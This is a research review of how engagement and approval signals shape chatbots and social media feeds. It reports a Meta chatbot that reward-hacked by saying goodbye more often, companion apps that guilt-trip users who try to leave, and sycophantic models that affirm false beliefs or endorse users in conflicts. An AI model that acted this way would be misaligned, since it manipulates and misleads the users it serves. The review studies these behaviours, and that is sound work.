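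Meta chose to train on hearts, a signal associated with people coming back, but this also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, when the chatbot has said something like "Bye! Sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% with no weight on hearts to 2.8% at the highest weight. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means the model learns to score well in a way that its makers did not intend.

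Companion apps often push back when a user tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said it was leaving, and the researchers judged the chatbot's reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a hook to arouse curiosity, or a character describing itself grabbing the user's arm. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

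To test whether these lines work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a plain goodbye back sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds after their goodbye. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity partly explained the effect of that line, and anger partly explained the effect of all the manipulative lines on the number of messages. Enjoyment explained none of it. In another experiment, people who read the arm-grabbing line said they would be much more likely to quit the app, but the "one more thing" line, which kept people longest, caused no such backlash.

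De Freitas and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether these lines come from developers' instructions, from optimisation or from some accident of training, or whether designers are aware of how common they are. All of the apps except Flourish sold premium extras at the time, and some also showed advertisements, so their makers had a motive to write such lines on purpose. But a model could also have learned them from romantic fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. Chai, which fine-tuned its chatbot on novels and openly selected replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, so tuning for retention doesn't reliably produce pleading. The audit shows a practice that serves retention and that at least one maker avoids, but it doesn't establish intent.

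### Agreement that nobody asked for

A chatbot can also become sycophantic without being trained on usage or approval data. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

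The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and about 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad. In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one expresses sympathy and tells him he is right. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs.

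Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They could still give the right answer, but did so less often when it might hurt someone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and avoidance of contradiction occur together in the human writing that models learn from.

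This is the clearest case of sycophancy as a pure side effect. A company might make its assistant friendlier out of kindness, or because people dislike cold assistants, and also make it somewhat more sycophantic. The finding matters more because Kirk and colleagues had found that newer models' responses increasingly sound warm and personally invested in the user.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) questions whether approval is the main cause of sycophancy. The researchers tested three families of small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, so they could see when the sycophancy appeared. The table gives the models' scores for social sycophancy in response to requests for advice and similar prompts. The last column is for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies.

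| Model | After first training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models were imitating examples. Yang and colleagues also ran two more tests, of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure and whether they echo users' opinions. Across the nine combinations of test and model, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than users' taste for flattery.

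These results don't contradict OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, because the three developers used fixed, public collections of preferred and rejected replies rather than a stream of reactions from hundreds of millions of users. Approval may also affect the earlier training stages indirectly. OpenAI says that some of its examples of ideal replies come from existing models, and if those models learned from approval, they could pass their habits to the next one. But a developer who removed every approval signal would probably still have a fairly agreeable chatbot, because much of the agreeableness is present before anyone rates a reply.

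### How common sycophancy is

The best-known comparison of chatbots with people is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on three sets of prompts. They measured the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do, counting only replies that clearly took a side.

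The first set was 3,027 general requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster, and the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

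The finding that models affirm users 49% more often than people do appears to mean 49 percentage points. The researchers describe their figures of 48, 51 and 47 as differences from the human baseline, and these average about 49. If so, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the general requests where they took a side, compared with 39% for people. A relative rise of 49% would bring the models' rate to only 58%.

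Two limitations also weaken these numbers somewhat. Many replies neither endorsed nor condemned anything, and for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions produced a reply that counted. The human baseline for the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected them, and individual readers may well have sided with the poster. However, Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used paid online workers' judgements instead of Reddit votes. Reddit readers also heard only the poster's side, so one-sided information doesn't explain the gap between them and the models.

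Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives much lower figures from actual use. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that an absent partner was in the wrong and helping people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

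Anthropic's 9% and Cheng's 51% can both be right. Anthropic counted every request for guidance, including questions such as how to spread out loan payments, which give a chatbot little opportunity for sycophancy. Cheng's team chose stories in which agreeing with the user was probably a mistake. The 25% figure is more relevant to how people deal with one another, but Anthropic produced it by evaluating its own product with one of its own models.

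Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. People pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic built practice scenarios from the ways people pushed back in these conversations, and had another copy of Claude score the replies against its written principles. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic made other changes at the same time and can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

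How much newer models have improved depends on the kind of sycophancy being measured. On some older tests, they show almost no *factual* sycophancy, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates of zero in 22 of 24 measurements on a group of recent models that included GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the old test could no longer show differences between methods, the paper uses a test of social sycophancy instead. A company could truthfully announce that its model no longer abandons correct facts when users object, even if the model still took users' side in family arguments.

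Sycophancy does not fall steadily with each new version of a chatbot. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini, gives average scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where higher means more sycophantic. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically significant but small, and 3.0 scored about the same as 2.0.

In the broadest recent survey of models, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and which way the user was leaning. On average the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the economists' main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument with participants if it supported their leaning. The survey found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.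 Decisions like these are milder matters than a family quarrel, so the survey is better evidence about the trend than about how chatbots handle conflict.

Most such tests use a model's API, the interface for software developers, and ordinary users may get different responses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests this by giving each model the same 1,000 Reddit posts through its API and its consumer app. According to the title, sycophancy differs between the two, so it is safer to treat any single rate as approximate.

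How agreeable chatbots become depends partly on how much agreement users want. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy. Participants in their experiments rated replies that endorsed their conduct 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that criticised it, and said they were 13% more likely to return. Users' first impressions can also be wrong. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations found rare cases in which Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and the people affected rated those conversations favourably at first. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings learns from these first impressions, which don't reflect how the advice turned out.

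Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people don't always prefer more agreement. Some of their 1,500 participants used the ordinary, moderately sycophantic chatbot, and others used one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. This is compatible with Cheng's result, because Cheng's study compared endorsement with criticism, while this one compared moderate flattery with heavier flattery. Training on approval may make a blunt chatbot more agreeable, but only up to about the level of today's models. That limit may be higher in personal disputes, since people deciding how to invest could lose money by believing flattery, while a man who wants to hear that his sister ruined her own birthday doesn't have that reason to want the truth.

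## What engagement-driven feeds do to attention, habits and social behaviour

Researchers have run experiments on tens of thousands of social media users. Most of this research is about *feeds*, the streams of posts or videos people see when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter).

In a chronological feed, the newest post from the accounts a person follows comes first. An engagement-ranked feed starts with whatever the person is most likely to react to. For each post, the software estimates the chance that this user will like it, reply to it or keep looking at it. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

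score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet and whether they would linger on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

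Suppose a woman would rather see a photo of her cousin's new baby than a stranger's post calling her party's voters idiots. The feed's software estimates a 30% chance that she will like the photo and a 1% chance that she will reply to it. For the insult, it estimates a 2% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply, since she may want to argue. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the insult scores 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52, so the feed shows her the insult first.

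Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from what people do, from *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. Stated preferences aren't always the better guide, because someone may ask for documentaries and then enjoy comedies more. But an angry reply is poor evidence that a person wants more of what made them angry. Companies still rely mostly on behaviour, because every visit produces data about it and few users fill in surveys.

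In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so at least on politics, the company was increasing use by showing people tweets they valued less.

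### Attention and habit

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain in *Digital addiction* that economists consider a product addictive if using it now makes people use it more later (*habit formation*) and if people use it more than they had planned to (a *self-control problem*). In 2020 they tested for each feature separately. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

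To test for habit formation, the economists offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used these apps 12 minutes a day (about 8%) less than the control group. If people had cut down only for the money, their use should have returned to its earlier level once the payments stopped.

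To test for self-control problems, the economists let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who were happy with how much they used these apps would have had no reason to pay to restrict themselves.

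Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over a hundred for 13%. Their paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), also reports that people seem to pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so a survey that asks people whether they are hooked may miss some who are.

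The 31% estimate is less solid than the experimental results because it depends on the model. The participants had answered Facebook advertisements, and they probably spent some of the browser time looking up things like recipes and train times. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, and think the tool would have had less effect without that help. However, the estimate rises when they reweight the sample to match the American population, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

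The best experiment on attention blocked all mobile internet, not just feeds. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a computer. One randomly assigned group started immediately, and the other started two weeks later. The first group's screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day.

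All participants took a computer test of how accurately they could keep concentrating on a dull task. Scores rose in each group during its own two weeks without mobile internet. They didn't change in the second group while it waited, so repeating the test probably doesn't explain the gain. Across both groups the effect was a *d*<sub>z</sub> of 0.23, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Cohen's d uses a different standard deviation, so the two aren't directly comparable. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to being ten years younger. Well-being and mental health improved more, with *d*<sub>z</sub> values of 0.45 and 0.56, but participants reported those themselves and knew they had given up mobile internet.

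Castelo and colleagues also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 87.5% would do so by chance if each outcome were as likely to rise as to fall and the three moved independently. The comparison between the groups is much better evidence.

Only 266 of the 467 volunteers set up the app, and only 119 kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Some people probably turned it off because they missed their feeds, and others because they needed a map. The main results include people who broke the block, which if anything makes the effects look smaller. But they leave out people who didn't finish the surveys, who had started with worse attention and mental health than the rest. The experiment shows that constant internet access reduces attention somewhat, but because the block also removed email,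 news and shopping, it doesn't show how much of that reduction comes from engagement-ranked feeds.

Research on short videos is more specific but mostly correlational. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short-form video more tended to have poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). If video use and attention both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.38 means that about 62% of people who watch more than the median have below-median attention, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

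The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) correctly points out that the meta-analysis found no strong associations, only weak ones with memory and language skills, and none with reasoning. However, a correlation of −0.38 is not small by the standards of psychology. The bigger problem is that its cause is unclear, since a student who finds it hard to concentrate on an essay may watch more videos for that reason.

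Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the endless scroll?*, reviewed 42 studies of short-form video in people aged 25 or under. Of these, 88% had questioned people only once, and none used records of what people had watched. The definition of excessive use ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. One of the few laboratory studies, which recorded brain responses during an attention task, compared 14 heavy users with 15 regular ones. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30. It is quite possible that short videos damage attention, but these studies could have found the same correlations even if the videos had no such effect.

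### Hostility and disagreement

Researchers have studied political hostility on social media far more than private quarrels. They usually measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party. They often ask people to rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is related to tolerance of disagreement, but someone can think very badly of the other party and still take criticism well from their spouse.

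Engagement ranking puts more hostility in front of people. Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility toward political opponents (0.24 standard deviations), and readers said they made them feel worse about the other side (0.17). The chronological tweets came from accounts each user had chosen to follow, so the difference wasn't simply due to people following angry accounts. But users reported their reactions immediately after reading each tweet, and the effect on their feelings may have faded within hours.

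If feeds have a lasting effect on hostility, people should become less hostile when they leave. Experiments that paid people to deactivate their accounts have had mixed results. In the first large one, Americans who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% got $150 to stay away for six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest got $25 to stay away for one. The effects on affective polarisation and on disagreement over issues were close to zero, and the sample was large enough to measure them precisely.

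In three experiments published in 2023, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed what people saw on the platforms. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* reports that the researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation over issues. The chronological feed made people use the platforms less and changed how much political content they saw, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation after up to three months. The other two changes didn't affect polarisation either.

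These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement ranking makes people hate each other. But chronological feeds also contain hostile posts, because some of the accounts people follow are hostile. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied users' exposure to hostile posts directly. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 election, who installed a browser extension. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, such as support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

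On the 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The uncertainty was wide, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect, but the two experiments point to the same conclusion. About three quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness changed while people scrolled, but Piccardi and colleagues found no effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

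The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that feeds contain hostile posts because hostility increases engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Moving the hostile posts didn't measurably change how long people spent on X either. If these results hold more generally, a company could show people less hostility without greatly reducing the time they spend on its platform.

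Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this over a much longer period. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months around the 2024 election. One alternative ranked posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity higher. Another also ranked insults and moral outrage lower, and a third added news from credible sources. The researchers had committed in advance to pooling the five alternatives, which together reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

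An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny. If polarisation follows a bell curve, about 51% of people with the new feeds would be less polarised than the average person with a normal feed, compared with 50% if the new feeds had no effect. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree effect with an average rise in American polarisation of 0.6 degrees a year, which makes it sound like reversing two and a half years of that rise. Both comparisons are accurate, because polarisation differs far more between people than it changes from year to year. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants kept their normal feeds on their phones. The new feeds had no effect on well-being or on empathy for the other party, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

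*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment on X's own ranking, which assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching feeds in either direction didn't change affective polarisation. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more (by 0.14 standard deviations) and became more conservative on policy and current events (by 0.12). People who moved the other way didn't change their political views. This suggests another reason why turning ranking off may do so little, which is that its earlier effects may persist.

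Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after people turned the ranking off, so turning off a ranked feed doesn't necessarily undo its effects. However, the people who started on the chronological feed were the 24% who weren't using X's default setting, and they may have been more or less easily influenced by posts than the rest. The finding also doesn't make the results on hostility evidence of harm, because turning the ranking on didn't increase polarisation either.

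Together, the experiments suggest that hostile posts make people feel somewhat colder toward the other party and that engagement ranking shows people more of them, but that switching to a chronological feed or leaving for a few weeks usually makes little difference. The participants did not have to stay friends with the people they rated.

### Face-to-face skill

The two best-known studies of screens and children's social skills had conflicting results. In 2014 the psychologist Yalda Uhls and her colleagues studied 51 preteens who spent five days at an outdoor education camp without screens, and 54 from the same school who carried on as usual. Both groups were asked to identify emotions in photographs of faces and in videos without dialogue before and after the five days. The campers' errors on the photographs fell from about 14 to about 9, a larger improvement than the other children made.

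The study doesn't show that the lack of screens caused the improvement. The researchers hadn't assigned the children at random, and the campers also spent five days hiking and living with their classmates, which might improve a child's reading of faces even if everyone watched television in the evening. Still, if children can improve this quickly through more time together, anything that reduces that time could plausibly leave them with less practice.

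In 2020 the sociologists Douglas Downey and Benjamin Gibbs compared two national groups of American children, one that started kindergarten in 1998 and one that started in 2010. Teachers and parents had rated the children's social skills, such as making friends and controlling their temper, up to the age of about eleven. Teachers rated the later group about as highly as the earlier one, and if anything slightly higher, although the later group should have done worse if screens were eroding these skills. Within the later group, children who used online games and social networks many times a day had somewhat lower ratings.

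This is evidence against a general collapse in social skills, but it might miss a gradual decline. Teachers may rate children against their classmates, so ratings could stay the same even if every class became a little more awkward. The study also ended before TikTok became popular, and most of the children were too young to have social media accounts. The two findings are compatible in any case, because a child could become slightly worse at reading faces without the teacher noticing, and parents or schools may have made up for lost practice in other ways.

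When Castelo and colleagues blocked mobile internet, people spent more time on a group of offline activities that included seeing others in person, exercising, reading and hobbies (*d*<sub>z</sub> = 0.70), and felt more socially connected (*d*<sub>z</sub> = 0.29). In the 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. Phones and feeds therefore seem to take some time away from being with other people. None of these researchers tested whether participants' social skills had improved.

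### Whether small average effects matter

Much of the disagreement about social media is over how to interpret numbers that both sides accept. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* notes that researchers studying digital media and well-being often report very similar correlations but draw opposite conclusions from them. Experimental results are disputed in the same way. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that five extra weeks away from Facebook or Instagram in 2020 improved an index of people's emotional state by about 0.05 standard deviations. When the result spread on X as "shocking" evidence of harm, Reason (2025) replied that the study had found little evidence that social media hurts its users.

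The sceptics have a good case about the average user. With an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, about 52% of the people who quit would be happier than the average person who stayed, compared with 50% if quitting had no effect. Most people would never notice that difference. Participants also know they have quit, and some expect to feel better, so even this small effect may be partly due to expectation.

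The other side argues that small effects add up when billions of people use a product. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that social media harms enough adolescents to show up in the mental health of whole populations. It puts American teenagers' average use at nearly five hours a day. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of a million teenagers are seriously distressed, and that a new product raises everyone's distress by 0.05 standard deviations. If distress follows a bell curve, 10.9% would now be above the same threshold, or about 9,000 more teenagers. An effect too small to matter in advice to one family could therefore still matter to a government.

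Average effects can also be a poor guide to the effects of heavy use. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups were better off than people who changed nothing, but the gains were larger and lasted longer among those who only cut down. This may be because people spend their first half-hour on messages from friends and their fourth hour on videos of strangers. Someone who quits loses both, so an experiment on quitting may understate the harm done by the fourth hour.

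People can benefit from a product even if they use too much of it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that overuse of social media due to self-control problems costs each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. These figures rest on strong assumptions, and economists' measures of value leave out the effects of one person's use on others.

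That omission matters because one person's use of social media affects other people. A teenager who quits alone still has friends who spend the evening on their phones, and may miss the party they arranged there. If everyone in her class quit, they might see more of each other. An experiment on individuals can't detect this, so it could underestimate the benefits of a world with less social media. It could also overestimate them, because the news and contacts that someone who quits alone still gets second-hand would disappear if everyone left.

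It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside rich Western countries. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, note that most research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that early evidence suggests the effects differ elsewhere. They plan a global experiment after pilots in three countries.

There is strong evidence that these products create habits. There is also evidence that they have small effects on hostility, and that constant access to the internet does some harm to attention. The evidence doesn't show that feeds have ruined a generation's ability to concentrate or get along, but the effects still matter, since one person in eight loses more than a hundred minutes a day to use they hadn't wanted.

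### What carries over to chatbots

The finding about habit is the most likely to carry over to chatbots. People can return to a feed or a chatbot out of habit and still wish they used it less. A company that uses return rates to tune a chatbot could therefore make it more habit-forming while believing it is making it more useful. The particular figures don't carry over. The 31% of use that was unwanted can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT, especially since many people open it for a single task, such as fixing a spreadsheet, and then close it.

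The findings on attention are the least applicable to chatbots. Ebster and colleagues identify three features of short-video apps that might affect attention: personalised selection, endless scrolling, and rapid jumps between videos. A chatbot also personalises its replies, but it normally waits after each one for the user to think of something to say, and a conversation may stay on a single problem for an hour. Chatbots may weaken concentration in other ways, for example by doing the hard part of an essay, but the research on feeds offers no evidence about that.

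Critics of engagement-ranked feeds often suggest ranking by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by taking the tweets collected for each user and keeping the ten that the user had rated most highly. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and few of them may have been polite tweets from political opponents.

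Asking users what they like partly fixes the problems caused by ranking feeds by clicks, but with chatbots it is closer to the cause of the problem. This is because OpenAI's thumbs-up signal and Meta's hearts both asked users what they liked. A chatbot company that switches from usage data to approval may end up with a chatbot that is somewhat less clingy but still flatters users.

Some problems with social media experiments should be less serious for chatbots. A person who stops using a companion app doesn't miss a party that her friends arranged on it. Experiments on individuals should therefore capture more of what happens when many people stop, though they would still miss effects on non-users. Gauthier and colleagues' results give a reason to study what happens when people start using chatbots as well as when they stop. If a chatbot has persuaded a woman that her sister is selfish, she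 may still believe it after she stops using the chatbot.

Of the evidence on feeds, the findings on hostility are the most likely to mislead when applied to chatbots. Feeds show people other people's quarrels, often at their worst, and the worry is that users come to despise strangers on the other side. A chatbot usually doesn't show the user angry strangers. It is given one side of the user's own quarrel, in private, and may tell him that he was right. He could become less willing to listen or apologise without feeling angrier, and perhaps while feeling calmer. The effects of feeds on polarisation, some weak and some stronger, are therefore no reason to think that agreeable chatbots are either harmless or harmful. Asking people to rate how warmly they feel toward the other party would also miss this change, because someone can feel warmly toward people who vote differently and still refuse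 to ring his sister after a quarrel.

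## Whether agreeable chatbots change how people handle conflict and disagreement

Cheng and colleagues studied private quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In each, some participants received a reply that endorsed their behaviour in a conflict, and others received one that condemned it. All then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

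### Three experiments on personal conflicts

The first two experiments, Studies 2a and 2b, used four posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one, someone whose wife is six weeks pregnant shares the news at a family Christmas, three weeks after their brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a mother tells off her sister for asking her 16-year-old daughter to cook dinner. Participants imagined being the poster and read one reply. Some read GPT-4o's original, which sided with the poster. Others read a version that the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite to reach the opposite verdict using the Reddit readers' arguments.

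In Study 2a, with 804 people, the researchers also varied the tone, making some replies of each kind warm and chatty and others plain. In Study 2b, with 801 people, they also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had written all of them.

In Study 3, 800 people each described a conflict from their own lives to one of two versions of GPT-4o and sent it eight messages. Only people who had experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, could take part. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Both had to be polite and acknowledge the user's feelings, and neither could suggest an action, such as apologising,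 unless the user asked about it.

The averages below are approximate, because they come from the differences and rounded percentages that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Experiment | In the right, if condemned | In the right, if endorsed | Willing to repair, if condemned | Willing to repair, if endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a (imagined) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Study 2b (imagined) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
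| Study 3 (own conflict) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

In the live chat, people whose chatbot endorsed them felt about 1.0 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot condemned them. The researchers' confidence intervals imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6 for the first difference and 0.25 for the second. If willingness to repair follows a bell curve, about 60% of the condemned group were more willing to make amends than the average person in the endorsed group, compared with 50% if the chatbots had made no difference. The endorsed group was still mildly inclined to make amends on average, scoring slightly above the middle of the scale.

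The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. This makes sense because people imagining a quarrel know only what they read in a short post, while people who lived through one have their own memories and have probably already decided who was at fault. The live chat is therefore the better guide to what happens outside an experiment.

In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a condemning reply and in 50% after an endorsing one. Writing an apology is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but the recipient was fictional. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or wrong, so the messages partly measure the same judgement as the rating of who was right.

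Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement had much the same effect on both ratings whether the reply began with a friendly "Hey there" or went straight to the verdict. People trusted the writer more, and rated the same reply more highly, when they thought the writer was human, but the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict about as much when they thought it came from an AI.

Participants were more willing to return to the endorsing chatbot than the condemning one, and they also trusted it more. They rated its competence 6 to 8% higher and its integrity 6 to 9% higher. Many called it "objective" or "fair", though participants used such words about equally often for both chatbots. In Study 2b, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that appearing objective makes sycophancy more harmful. But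 the researchers didn't assign people to see the adviser as objective, so the causation could also run the other way. People may call a verdict objective because they find it convincing.

### Agreement or criticism

None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot or a group that received no reply. The one-point gap in the live chat could therefore come from flattery making people more sure of themselves, from criticism making them less sure, or from both.

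The live chat results don't show whether flattery or criticism had the larger effect on how people rated themselves. If people would have rated themselves 5.0 without talking to a chatbot, endorsement raised the rating by 0.2 and condemnation lowered it by 0.8, so the experiment would mostly show that a critical chatbot can make people doubt themselves. If they would have rated themselves 4.4, endorsement raised the rating by 0.8 and condemnation lowered it by 0.2, so flattery would be the main cause.

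Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because, when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. This is plausible, since someone who admits to hiding a visit to an ex and gets back a balanced summary may feel excused. A comparison with a neutral chatbot could therefore understate sycophancy's influence, because the neutral chatbot would also be endorsing people a little.

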